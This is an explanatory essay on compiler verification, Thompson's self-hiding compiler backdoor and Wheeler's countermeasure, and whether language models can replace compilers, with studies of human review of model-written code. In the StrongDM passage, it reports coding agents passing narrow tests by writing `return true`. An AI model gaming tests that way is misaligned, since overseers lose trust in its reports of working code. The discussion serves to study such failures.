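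The program was mostly in PL/M-86, a simple language for Intel processors. Nobody can recover the original source from machine code, because compilation discards too much information. Nuclear Electric instead translated both into a third language, the one used by MALPAS, a set of program analysis tools that a British defence research establishment had developed. Ulbrich and Wägemann (2022), in *Verlässliche Echtzeitsysteme*, a university course on dependable real-time systems, describe the process:

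1. Engineers divided the contents of the chips into the original program units and disassembled them.
2. A modified translator converted the PL/M source into the MALPAS language. It also produced a table of variables and their addresses.
3. Another program used this table to replace addresses in the assembly with variable names. A second translator then converted the assembly into the MALPAS language.
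4. Software matched the source statements with groups of machine instructions, using calls, loops and branches as landmarks. Engineers helped where the match was unclear.
5. MALPAS worked out the effect of each source statement as a mathematical relationship between its inputs and outputs. It then checked whether the corresponding instructions always produced that effect.

For example, a source statement might set `TRIP` to true when `TEMP` is greater than `LIMIT`. This becomes a condition that must hold after the matching instructions have run. If the instructions used "greater than or equal to" instead, MALPAS would report that the condition could be violated when `TEMP` equals `LIMIT`.

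Ulbrich and Wägemann point out that the technique still needed a good deal of manual work, especially to match statements with instructions, although Pavey and Winsborrow called it highly automated. The disassembler couldn't handle floating-point instructions. The MALPAS language also had only one type of integer, so 8-bit, 16-bit and 32-bit numbers looked alike unless engineers added the distinction by hand. A comparison that ignored how eight bits represent a number could miss a bug like the one in GCC that made 1 greater than 255.

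### What the comparison found and what it cost

Ulbrich and Wägemann report 11 differences between the source and the machine code, one of which was a serious compiler defect. They took the number from a 2001 doctoral thesis by Buttle and say that the results had leaked without official publication. If the account is right, the comparison found at least one miscompilation in a program that people had already checked very thoroughly.

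Welbourne puts all the independent checking of the software at 250 person-years for about 100,000 lines of code. This includes reviews, analysis of the source and testing, as well as the comparison with the chips. Ulbrich and Wägemann write that Westinghouse, which supplied the system, had already put about as much effort into its own checks.

The independent analysis of the source produced about 2,000 comments. None concerned a possible malfunction of the protection system, but about 40 percent led to changes in the requirements or specifications and 8 percent to noncritical changes in the source. The rest required no change. Comments and compiler errors aren't directly comparable, but the requirements and specifications needed far more correction than the compiler's output.

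The same program of checks included about 55,000 randomly generated tests on the running system. A later guide for British inspectors, ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), explains what a number like this can show. (ONR is the Office for Nuclear Regulation.) To show with 99 percent confidence that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, a company needs around 50,000 tests without a failure. A system that failed exactly that often would pass them all with a probability of

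(1 − 0.0001)^50,000 ≈ 0.7 percent

But if a miscompilation affected only one demand in a million, the system would pass the same 50,000 tests about 95 percent of the time. Comparing the machine code with its source doesn't depend on choosing the right test input, so it can find errors that these tests would probably miss.

The Independent reported on a letter in which a professional society identified gaps in the evidence that the program met its specification. Brian Wichmann, who led the society's group on safety-critical software, said that Nuclear Electric had done a good job but questioned whether anyone could rely on 100,000 lines of code. Comparing the chips with the source doesn't answer this criticism, because both could contain the same mistake.

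An official study group under Littlewood recommended recording the experience from Sizewell B while people still remembered it, and expected other industries to benefit as well (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998, *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*). The nuclear industry, at least, has continued the approach. Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* reports that the engineering company Atkins will use MALPAS on the protection software of two new British reactors. Those reactors use the UK EPR design, for which ONR lists compiler validation among the independent checks on the protection system.

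### A compiler that hides its own corruption

The compiler faults described so far were accidents. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described how someone could deliberately corrupt a compiler and leave no trace in any source code.

The attack works because developers often compile a new version of a compiler with the previous version. Thompson first gave a harmless example. C programmers write `\v` for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. To add `\v` to a compiler, a developer writes the number 11 in the compiler's source once and compiles it. The new compiler accepts `\v`, so the developer can then replace 11 with `\v` in the source. The number is no longer in the source, but each compiler builds it into the next one.

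An attacker could pass on a backdoor in the same way:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that the compiler recognizes the Unix login program and inserts code that accepts a secret password.
2. The attacker adds a second change, so that the compiler also recognizes its own source and inserts both changes there.
3. The attacker compiles this version and installs it as the official compiler.
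4. The attacker removes both changes from the source.

The source code of both the login program and the compiler is now clean. But compiling the clean compiler source with the installed compiler produces a compiler that contains both changes again. Neither reviewing every line of source nor rebuilding everything from source would reveal the changes.

Inspecting the machine code could reveal the attack. The secret password requires a comparison and a branch that do not correspond to anything in the login program's source, so they are untraceable code. A translation validation tool would find that the login function's machine code does not match its source. But Thompson noted that an attacker could also corrupt other programs that handle code, such as an assembler or a loader, or the processor's microcode. An engineer who inspects the code with a corrupted disassembler may see only what the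 attacker wants them to see.

CompCert's proof doesn't offer complete protection either, because it covers the compiler written in Coq, while users run a program produced from it by an ordinary OCaml compiler. If an attacker corrupted the OCaml compiler, the proof would still be valid, but it would no longer describe the program users run.

### Wheeler's diverse double-compiling

David A. Wheeler proposed a test for this attack in 2005 and developed it further in his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. It uses a second compiler that comes from somewhere else. Call the suspect compiler A, its source code s and the second compiler T. In the simplest case, A's developers built A by compiling s with an earlier copy of A. The test then works like this:

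1. Compile s with T. The result, A₁, contains different instructions from A, because T translates differently. But it comes from the same source, so it should do the same job.
2. Compile s with A₁. The result is A₂.
3. Compare A₂ with A, bit by bit.

If A matches its source, A₂ and A should be identical, because compilers that implement the same source code built both from the same input. If A contains Thompson's attack, the two should differ, because T didn't insert the attack into A₁, so A₁ couldn't insert it into A₂.

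Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions. T must compile s correctly and must not contain an attack that recognizes s, but T can have other bugs and can produce slow code. The computer and the programs used for the test must also be free of the attack. The tester needs the exact source, versions and settings from which the developers built A. Finally, s must not depend on behavior that the C standard leaves open, because T and A might handle that behavior differently.

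Compilation also has to be repeatable. If a compiler writes the current time into its output, for example, two untampered copies will differ. In Wheeler's first trial, with a small compiler called tcc, the results initially differed partly because tcc did not set some unused bytes in certain constants. Wheeler later applied the method to GCC and to a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, where it exposed the corruption.

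A match shows only that A corresponds to its source. Somebody still has to read s to check for backdoors. The method also isn't designed to find ordinary compiler bugs. The version of LLVM that dropped the case where x is 0 had a faulty safety check in its source, and a binary that matched that source would make the same mistake.

### What each method leaves to trust

Security researchers use the term "trusted computing base" for everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. Kanabar (2023), in *Verified compilation of a purely functional language to a realistic machine semantics*, argues that the appeal of a verified compiler is that this base can be very small. The other methods depend on different things:

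| Method | What it compares or proves | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Every translation from C to assembly, in advance | The descriptions of C and the processor, Coq, the tools that build CompCert, the preprocessor and type-checker, and the assembler and linker unless Valex checks them |
| seL4 validation | One executable and its C source | The processor description, the conversion and checking tools, the solvers, and code outside the comparison |
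| Sizewell B | The contents of memory chips and their source | The disassembler, both translators, MALPAS, and the engineers' manual work |
| Diverse double-compiling | A compiler's executable and its own source | The second compiler, the computer used for the test, and whoever reviewed the compiler's source |

The comparison uses a description of C, but the entries for seL4 don't include it, because the researchers had already proved that the C code, as described, meets the specification. If the comparison succeeds, the executable matches the C code as described, so it also meets the specification, whether or not the description of C is right in general. If the description gave the wrong meaning to some C operation, and GCC compiled that operation differently in a way that affected the kernel's results, the comparison would fail.

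CompCert could provide the same benefit if a proof about the source used CompCert's own description of C. Reviewing source code by eye does not give this protection, because the reviewer may misunderstand an operation that the compiler translates correctly. For the parts of seL4 that both proofs cover, people can concentrate on the specification, the processor description and the proof tools, because an error in the C code or the compiler would go undetected only if one of those were wrong.

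## Can a language model be treated like a compiler?

The methods described so far start from something with an exact meaning, such as a C program or a Simulink model, and check whether the tool translated it faithfully. People usually give a language model a request in English, however. Some programmers still expect model-written code to end up like assembly, which almost everyone uses without reading.

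### The case for no longer reading the code

Haldar, in *LLMs are compilers*, compares a language model to a compiler that translates English into a high-level language. Dash (2026), in *Coding agents as the new compilers*, recalls programmers he knew who at first checked the assembly their compilers produced, then learned to trust the compilers and stopped looking. He expects teams to write specifications and enforce tests on the result, but not inspect the code. Manton (2026), in *Read the code*, quotes a similar prediction by the developer Steve Troughton-Smith but still reads everything AI helps him write.

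Models don't have to be perfect for this argument to work. Early compilers also produced slow and faulty code, as Das (2025) points out, and they improved. Today's compilers still have bugs. Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, notes that nobody has formally verified GCC, Clang or the other major compilers, and that very few people use a verified one. Programmers stopped reading assembly because errors became rare and ordinary testing caught many of the rest, and they could stop reading model-written code for the same reasons.

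Some teams already work without routine review. Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a chip company that didn't review code by default because it trusted its tests. The company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

One team at the software company StrongDM has gone further by barring people from writing or reviewing code. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, explains that tests alone weren't enough, because the team's coding agents (language models that edit files and run programs on their own) could pass a narrow test by writing `return true`. The team now writes scenarios describing what users should be able to do, and often stores them outside the codebase. It runs the software against imitations of services such as Slack and Jira, and estimates what fraction of the runs would satisfy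 a user. A high fraction may be good enough for office software, but it would be weak evidence that fly-by-wire controls are safe.

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus argues that agents can now serve every purpose of code review at lower cost than people. But he would keep human approval for high-risk changes and for regulated code, where a named person must bear legal responsibility. According to Duarte's summary of his views, the software engineer Philip Su compares programming to chess, where machines already play better than people. Su expects human intervention in code to become a risk one day, but he doesn't yet recommend codebases that no one reads.

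### Repeatability is a weaker objection than it seems

Critics often start by pointing out that a model can answer the same request in different ways. In *I still care about the code* (2025), Birgitta Böckeler of the consultancy Thoughtworks calls language models "inferrers" because they lack a compiler's repeatable, predictable output. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, adds that a model update can change the results even when the user has set the randomness to zero.

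In *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, Haldar replies that engineers routinely build predictable systems from unpredictable parts. For example, programmers can write reliable software that uses automatic memory management, even though nobody knows exactly when it will run. He suggests handling models the same way, with detailed specifications, tests and feedback.

Das observes that the output of optimizing compilers can vary too, and that nobody minds as long as the program keeps its meaning. He is right that variation does no harm in itself. Output can also be repeatable and wrong, as it would be if a model turned "above 2,500 feet" into `Altitude > 250` on every run. Most miscompilations are repeatable as well.

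In an example from Trail of Bits, three models produced the same Python translation of a C function that adds 1 to an integer. Trail of Bits objects that the meaning changed, because Python integers can grow without limit while overflow in C is undefined. By the definition of correct compilation given earlier, however, the translation is correct, because C allows any result after an overflow. It would be wrong only if the developer relied on what a particular compiler did, such as wrapping around to a negative number. Trail of Bits acknowledges that this can't be determined from the C code alone.

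In *AI Won't Eat Compilers*, Pike considers replacing the compiler with a model. He cites a figure of 15,000 build jobs an hour on GitHub in 2023. If the model were right 99.9 percent of the time, about 15 of those jobs would go wrong every hour. Pike thinks the error rate would have to be well below one in a billion. That requirement is a good reason not to let a model translate C into object code. It is less relevant to a team that uses a model to write C, because the team can check the result once, keep it and compile it with an ordinary compiler.

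### What an English requirement leaves open

Keles imagines a model that never makes things up and always produces a plausible version of what the user asked for. Even this model would have to guess, because many different programs can satisfy the same English request. An invented requirement for an autopilot shows the problem:

"Disconnect the autopilot if two airspeed readings disagree by more than 20 knots for two seconds."

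A model might write this C function:

```
void check_airspeed(int left, int right) {
    static int count = 0;          /* keeps its value between calls */
    if (abs(left - right) > 20)
        count = count + 1;
    else
        count = 0;
    if (count >= 20)
        disconnect_autopilot();
}
```

The function looks reasonable, but it depends on several decisions that nobody stated in the requirement:

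| Open question | What this code does | A reasonable alternative | A case where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the check run? | Assumes ten times a second | Measures the time with a clock | If the check runs 20 times a second, this code disconnects after about one second |
| What if the readings briefly agree? | Starts again from zero | Lowers the count by one | The readings disagree 15 times, agree once and disagree 15 more times. This code never disconnects, but the alternative does |
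| What if a sensor has no data? | Treats whatever number arrives as an airspeed | Ignores the reading | A failed sensor delivers 0 during cruise. This code disconnects, but the alternative doesn't |
| How precise are the readings? | Accepts only whole knots | Keeps tenths of a knot | The readings are 250.9 and 230.0. If the fractions are dropped first, this code sees a difference of exactly 20 and does nothing |

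"More than 20" excludes exactly 20 knots, so a model that wrote `>=` would have made a mistake. But as the last row shows, a real difference of 20.9 knots can reach the function as exactly 20. "Two seconds" is also ambiguous, because at ten readings a second, the twentieth reading comes only 1.9 seconds after the first.

Choices like these affect safety. Resetting the count keeps brief disturbances from disconnecting the autopilot, but it could also let an intermittent sensor fault continue indefinitely without triggering the check. Someone who understands the aircraft has to decide which risk matters more. If a model makes the choice and nobody reads the code, the team may not know that a choice was made.

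In the definition of correct compilation, T(x) ⊆ P(x), the C standard determines P(x), the set of allowed results. No equivalent document determines the allowed results for the airspeed requirement. In the second row of the table, for instance, no document establishes whether the autopilot should disconnect, so nobody can prove that either program is a mistranslation. The requirement lacks what computer scientists call formal semantics. This is the main difference between giving a request to a model and giving source code to a compiler.

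Once the C function is written, all four questions have answers, so the compiler doesn't need any information about autopilots. It can still choose registers or replace a branch with a "select" instruction, but the executable must set `count` to zero when the difference is 20. An executable that added one instead would be miscompiled, and a single test could reveal the error.

C also leaves some behavior undefined. If a failed sensor delivered the most negative integer, for example, subtracting an ordinary airspeed from it would overflow. The C standard identifies overflow as undefined, so reviewers know to look for it and analysis tools can check for it, but there is no comparable list of what English leaves undefined.

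A more structured prompt doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Imprompt* (Wu, Yang and Murali, 2026) presents a small programming language with conditions and loops, in which some steps are instructions to a language model. The paper defines two ways to compile a program. One turns the whole program into a single prompt and relies on the model to follow the conditions. The other sends the instructions one at a time and uses ordinary software to enforce their order. The same program can behave differently depending on the method, so Wu and colleagues conclude that the compilation method defines what a program in such a language means. In C, by contrast, the standard defines the meaning and every compiler has to follow it.

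### Errors that developers can't fix in the tool

Eline thinks the most important difference is what happens after someone reports a bug. A compiler's developers can find the faulty code, repair it and add a test to keep the fault from returning. For example, correcting a faulty safety check in LLVM fixes it for everyone who installs the new version.

A language model's behavior comes from a huge set of numbers that its developers adjust through training. Eline points out that nobody can trace a wrong program to particular numbers and correct them. Developers can train the model further, but they can't be sure that this removes the fault or leaves everything else unchanged.

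Tomassetti, in *AI Coding Feels Like Using an Unreliable Compiler*, also contrasts language models with conventional code generators, which become more reliable over time because people can fix them. A team that uses a language model can add a sentence to the prompt, such as "reset the count when the readings agree", and a test that fails if the code does anything else. This protects the team's own program but doesn't change the model, so another team with a similar requirement could run into the same problem.

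### The text that people keep

Programmers keep their source code and can discard the object code because they can always recompile. Das points out that people who program with models usually do the opposite. They keep the generated code, and when they find a bug, they give it back to the model to change. He compares this to storing a compiler's binary output and editing it by hand.

The code then becomes the main record of what the program does, so whoever changes it has to understand it. Trail of Bits describes a faulty fix to Vendetect, its tool for finding copied code. After the tool crashed on a developer's computer, the model Claude attributed the crash to a recursive function (one that calls itself) and rewrote it. The tool stopped crashing but no longer produced any output. The real cause was two files whose names differed only in capitalization, a difference macOS ignores by default.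 The tool's author discovered that Claude had replaced a working function by running the program and its tests.

If a team kept only the prompt and regenerated the code for each new version, the autopilot function might reset its count in one version and lower it by one in the next, even though nobody had changed the requirement. For flight software, the team would have to verify each version from scratch.

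The model can also change. A company could prevent this by running a model on its own computers and never updating it, just as AdaCore fixed the compiler version for its traceability study. Dash recommends locally run models for a different reason, to make teams less dependent on the large AI companies. Fixing the version would make earlier test results more useful, but the airspeed requirement would be just as ambiguous.

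### A specification that leaves no choice

It is possible to use a model as one stage of a compiler if people give it something more precise than English. Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, present a language in which programmers write only formal specifications. To specify a function that finds the largest number in a list, they write two conditions:

```
r in list
for x in list:
    x <= r
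```

The result `r` must be in the list, and no number in the list may be greater than `r`. For the list 3, 7, 5, only 7 meets both conditions. Without the second condition, 3 and 5 would be acceptable too.

Djinnlang doesn't allow such ambiguity. Let q(x, o) mean that output o meets the specification for a valid input x. The model has to write a program and prove three things about it and the specification:

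1. No input has two acceptable outputs. If q(x, o₁) and q(x, o₂), then o₁ = o₂.
2. Every valid input has at least one acceptable output.
3. The program always produces that output.

A conventional program translates the specification into these proof tasks. Once the model has answered, a check confirms that it hasn't altered the tasks or used commands that would let it skip a proof, and then a proof checker called Dafny verifies the answers. If all the proofs succeed, nobody has to read the code to know that its results match the specification.

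The autopilot's specification would fail the first proof if it didn't define what happens at exactly 20 knots. If the threshold were mistakenly written as 200 knots instead of 20, the specification would still pass all three proofs, just as a qualified code generator accurately translates a wrong threshold.

Henniger and colleagues gave three specifications to two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and both completed all the proofs. Including a round of optimization, the work took 21 hours and $1,026 with Claude Fable 5.1, and 33 minutes and an estimated $47 with GPT-6 Astra. But the proofs didn't cover speed or memory. On the hardest Sudoku puzzles, one model's optimized program took 0.13 seconds and the other's took 47.8 seconds. GPT-6 Astra's first version of a file compression program ran out of stack memory and crashed, even though all its proofs had been completed. For flight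 software, engineers would still have to analyze the executable's running time and stack use.

### Could a company qualify a language model?

A model that writes flight software can introduce errors, so a company that wanted to skip checks on its output at Level A would have to qualify it to TQL-1, the strictest level. Some of the evidence would be easy to supply, but the most important parts don't exist:

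| Evidence for TQL-1 | Could a company supply it for a language model? |
|---|---|
| What the project needs from the tool | Yes |
| Detailed requirements, including every rule for translating input into code | No, because training doesn't produce such rules |
| A defined response to faulty input | No, because nobody has defined which English requests are faulty |
| Tests of every detailed requirement | No, because there are no detailed requirements to test |
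| Structural coverage of the tool | Yes, but it would mean little, because largely the same code runs whatever the prompt |
| Tests of the outside routines that the tool calls | Yes, with a lot of work |
| Tests on the user's own computers | Yes, if the company runs a fixed version there |

ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), a presentation from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, raises similar doubts about how developers trained the tool, how often it misses errors or gives false alarms, and whether anyone can explain its decisions. It concludes that a person has to stay involved until the qualification standard changes. Some work on standards has begun, and ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), from the same workshop, lists a draft standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

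A company might offer statistics instead of detailed requirements. By ONR's calculation for nuclear systems, about 50,000 tests without a failure would support a claim that the model makes a mistake in no more than one request in 10,000. The requests would have to resemble the project's own, and someone would have to decide whether each answer was right. Even then, the evidence would be too weak. If a program took 5,000 requests and the model made mistakes at exactly that rate, the chance of at least one mistake would be

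1 − (1 − 0.0001)^5,000 ≈ 39 percent

Human programmers may well make more mistakes than that, but nobody proposes to skip the checks on their code.

Qualifying a separate checker is more realistic. MathWorks' customers already do this when they qualify the code inspector instead of the generator. With Djinnlang, a company would have to gather evidence about the translator and the proof checker, which are conventional programs, and could treat the model as untrusted. It would also have to verify the output of the compiler that turns the proven program into an executable.

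A model used only to automate a check for errors would need a lower qualification level, TQL-5. The company would still have to define which errors the model should find and show that it finds them. That is hard because the model may find an error in one file and miss the same kind of error in another.

### Human programmers would fail the same test

A human programmer doesn't have a compiler's properties either. Two programmers would probably write different functions for the airspeed requirement, and the same person might write a different one next year. Nobody can inspect a programmer's brain for the cause of a bug. DO-178C deals with this by requiring evidence about the product from reviews and tests.

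The car industry works in a similar way. *Generation and Verification* (2026), a study of AI coding assistants for automotive software, explains that developers can't accept a model's output blindly, because they have to review every change, trace it to a requirement and check it against coding standards. Generated C code scored better on automatic checks than production code written by the company's engineers, but the study attributes this to how the checkers score code and doesn't conclude that the generated code was better.

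A language model therefore fits these processes better as a programmer than as a compiler. The airspeed requirement would be a high-level requirement, and a designer would have to turn it into low-level requirements that state how often the check runs and when the count resets. Reviewers could then check the model's code against those low-level requirements. For Level D software, which has no objectives for source code, a company could leave the code unread without claiming that the model is like a compiler.

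Böckeler recommends considering how bad an error would be, how likely it is, and how likely someone is to notice it. In flight controls, an error could be catastrophic, and nobody can state a reliable error rate for a model on a new project. The process therefore depends on noticing errors, and replacing the programmer with a model may make that harder in two ways.

When a language model writes the code, the team may lose the incidental checking that Heimdahl and colleagues described, such as a programmer noticing that a requirement doesn't cover a failed sensor. A model can also point out gaps, especially if asked to list its assumptions, but an engineer then has to read the list and settle each point.

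The other is the amount of code. Tomassetti describes a "review cliff", where someone writes twenty lines of instructions and receives 5,000 lines of code. Monperrus believes that reviewers in this position approve code because it looks right and passes its tests, so their approval provides little assurance. He would have other agents review the code instead, preferably ones based on different models, because related models may miss the same errors. If he is right about human reviewers, model-written code weakens one of the main checks that flight software relies on.

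## What human reviewers find and miss in model-written code

Since the 1970s, researchers have studied how well people find errors in code, mostly code that other people wrote. Their results give a baseline for judging Monperrus's claim that human approval of model-written code provides little assurance.

### Formal inspections and everyday review

In 1976, Michael Fagan of IBM described a formal way to inspect code. A small team with assigned roles studies the code in advance and then goes through it in a meeting. The inspectors look for the kinds of errors listed on a checklist and record each one they find. The programmer then corrects the errors, and the moderator who led the meeting checks that every fix was made.

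Most programmers today know a lighter kind of review. A programmer submits a pull request, a proposed change to a shared program. A colleague reads the changed lines, comments on them, and approves the change or asks for corrections. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) describes this practice as informal, iterative and tool-based. A review under DO-178C is closer to an inspection, because the reviewer must judge the code against its low-level requirements and a coding standard.

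Everyday code reviews find fewer defects than people expect. In Bacchelli and Bird's 2013 study of code review at Microsoft, developers and managers named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. But relatively few review comments concerned defects, and most of those were about small logical errors. Reviewers more often suggested code improvements, and the reviews helped colleagues keep up with each other's work. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) likewise concludes that most problems fixed during review affect how easy the code is to change later.

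In *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument*, Depierre (2026) draws two rules of thumb from research on human-written code. Reviewers find few defects when they read more than about 400 lines an hour, and after about an hour they tire and find fewer still. At that rate, the 5,000 lines of code in Tomassetti's example would take at least twelve and a half hours to read. Depierre guesses that most people can manage about two one-hour sessions a day, so the review would take more than six working days. Even reading at this pace doesn't guarantee that a reviewer finds the errors.

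### Experiments on reviewing model-written code

Depierre would change his mind if researchers showed how well people find defects in model-written code, and how fast. Four recent experiments provide part of an answer:

- Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked programmers to judge short statements that a model had written about what a function does.
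- Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, asked developers to accept or reject a suggested change.
- Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked reviewers' eyes as they read code with and without a label saying that a model had written it.
- Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, varied what reviewers were told about the author.

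| Experiment | Participants | Errors in the material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and Murali | 86 Python programmers | Real mistakes by models, in half of the statements | 74% accuracy on correct statements, 49% on incorrect ones |
| Singh and colleagues | 385 developers | Some suggested changes were incorrect | More acceptance of incorrect changes when the code was complex |
| Khojah and colleagues | 32 practitioners | Planted faults, but no scoring of who found them | Up to 60% more time on labelled code, with no closer reading |
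| Butler and colleagues | 447 Microsoft engineers | Up to four planted bugs in each piece of code | No effect of an AI label on ratings of the code |

Kaufman and Murali's experiment gives the clearest detection rate. Each participant saw ten Python functions, each with an assertion, a line that stops the program if a condition is false. One function takes two lists, `l1` and `l2`, and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. A model wrote this assertion about its result, `ret`:

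```
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

The assertion can stop a program that is working properly, even though it looks like a restatement of the requirement. Suppose the first list is [1, 1, 2] and the second is [1, 4]. The function correctly returns [1], but the assertion goes through the first list, finds 1 twice, and compares the result with [1, 1].

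Participants recognized incorrect assertions like this one 49 percent of the time, no better than chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct. Explanations in English didn't help overall. Poor explanations led to worse judgments than accurate ones did, and made participants more confident than they were with no explanation. When ten other developers described their reasoning aloud, they often compared each part of the assertion with the function's documentation. Developers can miss an error this way if every part sounds right by itself.

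The assertions came from two old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the experiment tested whether people notice mistakes. The functions it used were short enough for an online survey, and Singh and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers do worse as code becomes more complex.

### Labels change attention more than results

Knowing that a model wrote the code doesn't seem to make people much better at reviewing it. Singh and colleagues found no detectable effect of a "human" or "AI" label on whether developers made the right decision. Khojah and colleagues used only human-written code in their experiment, so any difference came from the label. Reviewers spent about 15 seconds longer looking at one labelled passage of 25 lines. Many said they had read labelled code more thoroughly, but their eyes moved across it in steps of the same length, which indicates that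 they read it no more closely.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an earlier study with 28 students. Those who knew that a model had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checks and did better at parts of the task. The paper also describes an experiment that Perry and others published in 2023, in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more confident that it was secure. That experiment is now mainly of historical interest because the assistants have changed so much.

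Butler and colleagues didn't report how many planted bugs the Microsoft engineers found. But some engineers left no comments, even on code that contained bugs, so the researchers began to require at least one. A different label, the author's seniority, did affect the engineers' ratings. They rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was attributed to a junior engineer rather than a very senior one. Reviewers apparently rely on an author's reputation when they are unsure of their own judgment, and a model's reputation could affect them in the same way.

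None of these experiments asked engineers to review flight or nuclear software under its usual rules. A DO-178C reviewer has low-level requirements, a coding standard and usually a checklist, and knows that an authority may examine the records. These conditions might raise the detection rate well above 49 percent, but nobody has shown by how much. The LADEE team's formal inspections come closer to this setting, but the number of defects the inspectors missed can't be inferred from the number they found.

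### Why model-written code can be harder to review

A reviewer usually knows something about the colleague who wrote the code, such as which parts of the program they understand well, and can ask them about any line that looks odd. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026), based on work with 17 practitioners and a survey of 43 software professionals, points out that a reviewer of model-written code has neither advantage. Every line the model writes also looks equally confident, so the reviewer can't tell from the code which parts were guesses. A careful reviewer would have to suspect every line, which becomes impractical when a change covers thousands of them.

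Tidy code can rest on an unstated guess, as in the airspeed function described earlier, where a count of 20 assumes ten checks a second. A human author could tell a reviewer where the 20 came from, but a model may give a convincing explanation whether or not the number is right. Kaufman and Murali's results show that poor explanations can make people more confident.

Unusual code is also harder to interpret when a model wrote it. A game developer in Khojah and colleagues' study said that there was probably a reason for strangely complex code if a person had written it, but that the same complexity in model-written code was simply strange. In *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs*, ezyang gives the example of models that keep adding checks for errors that the rest of the program already rules out. A reviewer has to understand the whole program to know whether such a check is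 needed.

A model's high success rate also makes reviewers' objections less likely to be justified. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, half of the assertions were wrong. If 95 out of 100 had been correct, and programmers had judged correct and incorrect assertions as accurately as before, they would have objected to about 25 correct assertions and caught two or three of the five incorrect ones. Only about one objection in eleven would have been justified. They would have judged 73 of the 100 assertions correctly, while someone who approved everything unread would have been right 95 times but missed all five errors. Reviewers who notice that their objections are usually mistaken have a good reason to object less often, even though the remaining errors could be serious.

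### Do reviewers become less careful?

Reviewers say they are stricter with model-written code. In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners, 61 percent said they required more evidence for model-written changes than for human-written ones. About 44 percent said they would block a model-written change if they still had doubts about it, compared with 19 percent for a human-written one.

Records of real reviews suggest that this caution may fade. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents on GitHub during 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9 percent of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while their line-specific comments fell from an average of 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The changes weren't getting smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the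 same projects fell.

Yu and colleagues think that habit explains this better than a justified increase in trust, but they did not measure the code's quality. All four of the main agents were updated during the year, so their code may have deserved more approvals. The drop in comments is also weak evidence of carelessness, since reviewers write fewer comments when they find less to correct. Reviewers' median response time rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but probably more because of a growing backlog than slower reading.

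Developers' accounts differ. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), one participant said they had used the tools much more cautiously six months earlier, while another reported spending more time checking whether code was correct, secure and easy to maintain.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) used later bug fixes to check whether reviewers were letting many more defects through at a company that had told its programmers to double their output. In the week after merging a change labelled as AI-written, programmers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after merging their other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. The records didn't show whether a fix was for code in the earlier change, and a week is too short for rare faults to appear.

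Many model-written changes receive no human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset had no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. People often gave the agents instructions instead of assessing the code themselves. An approval on such a project is therefore poor evidence that a person read the code.

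### What maintainers would merge

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes to merge into the shared program. Their decisions show what a knowledgeable reviewer finds in code that has already passed its tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 model-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The changes were attempts to solve problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automatic tests to check solutions.

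Maintainers are not always consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68 percent of these. After adjusting for this rate, METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the model-written changes that had passed the tests.

Reviewers rejected some changes for their style or for not following the project's conventions. They rejected others because they broke other code or didn't solve the original problem, faults that the tests had missed. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, and the models had only one attempt, while a human programmer can normally respond to comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what models can do.

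*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder test for newer models, grades code changes against standards for merging. It was made by Cognition, which sells a coding agent. When the test came out in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8 percent. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent.

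Graders score each solution against a weighted list of criteria, and a solution that fails any blocking criterion gets zero. These scores are therefore not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. If the overall score is a simple average, at least 49.1 percent of Claude Fable 5.2's solutions must have passed every blocking criterion, since none can score more than 100 percent. The share could be much higher if many solutions lost points on non-blocking criteria.

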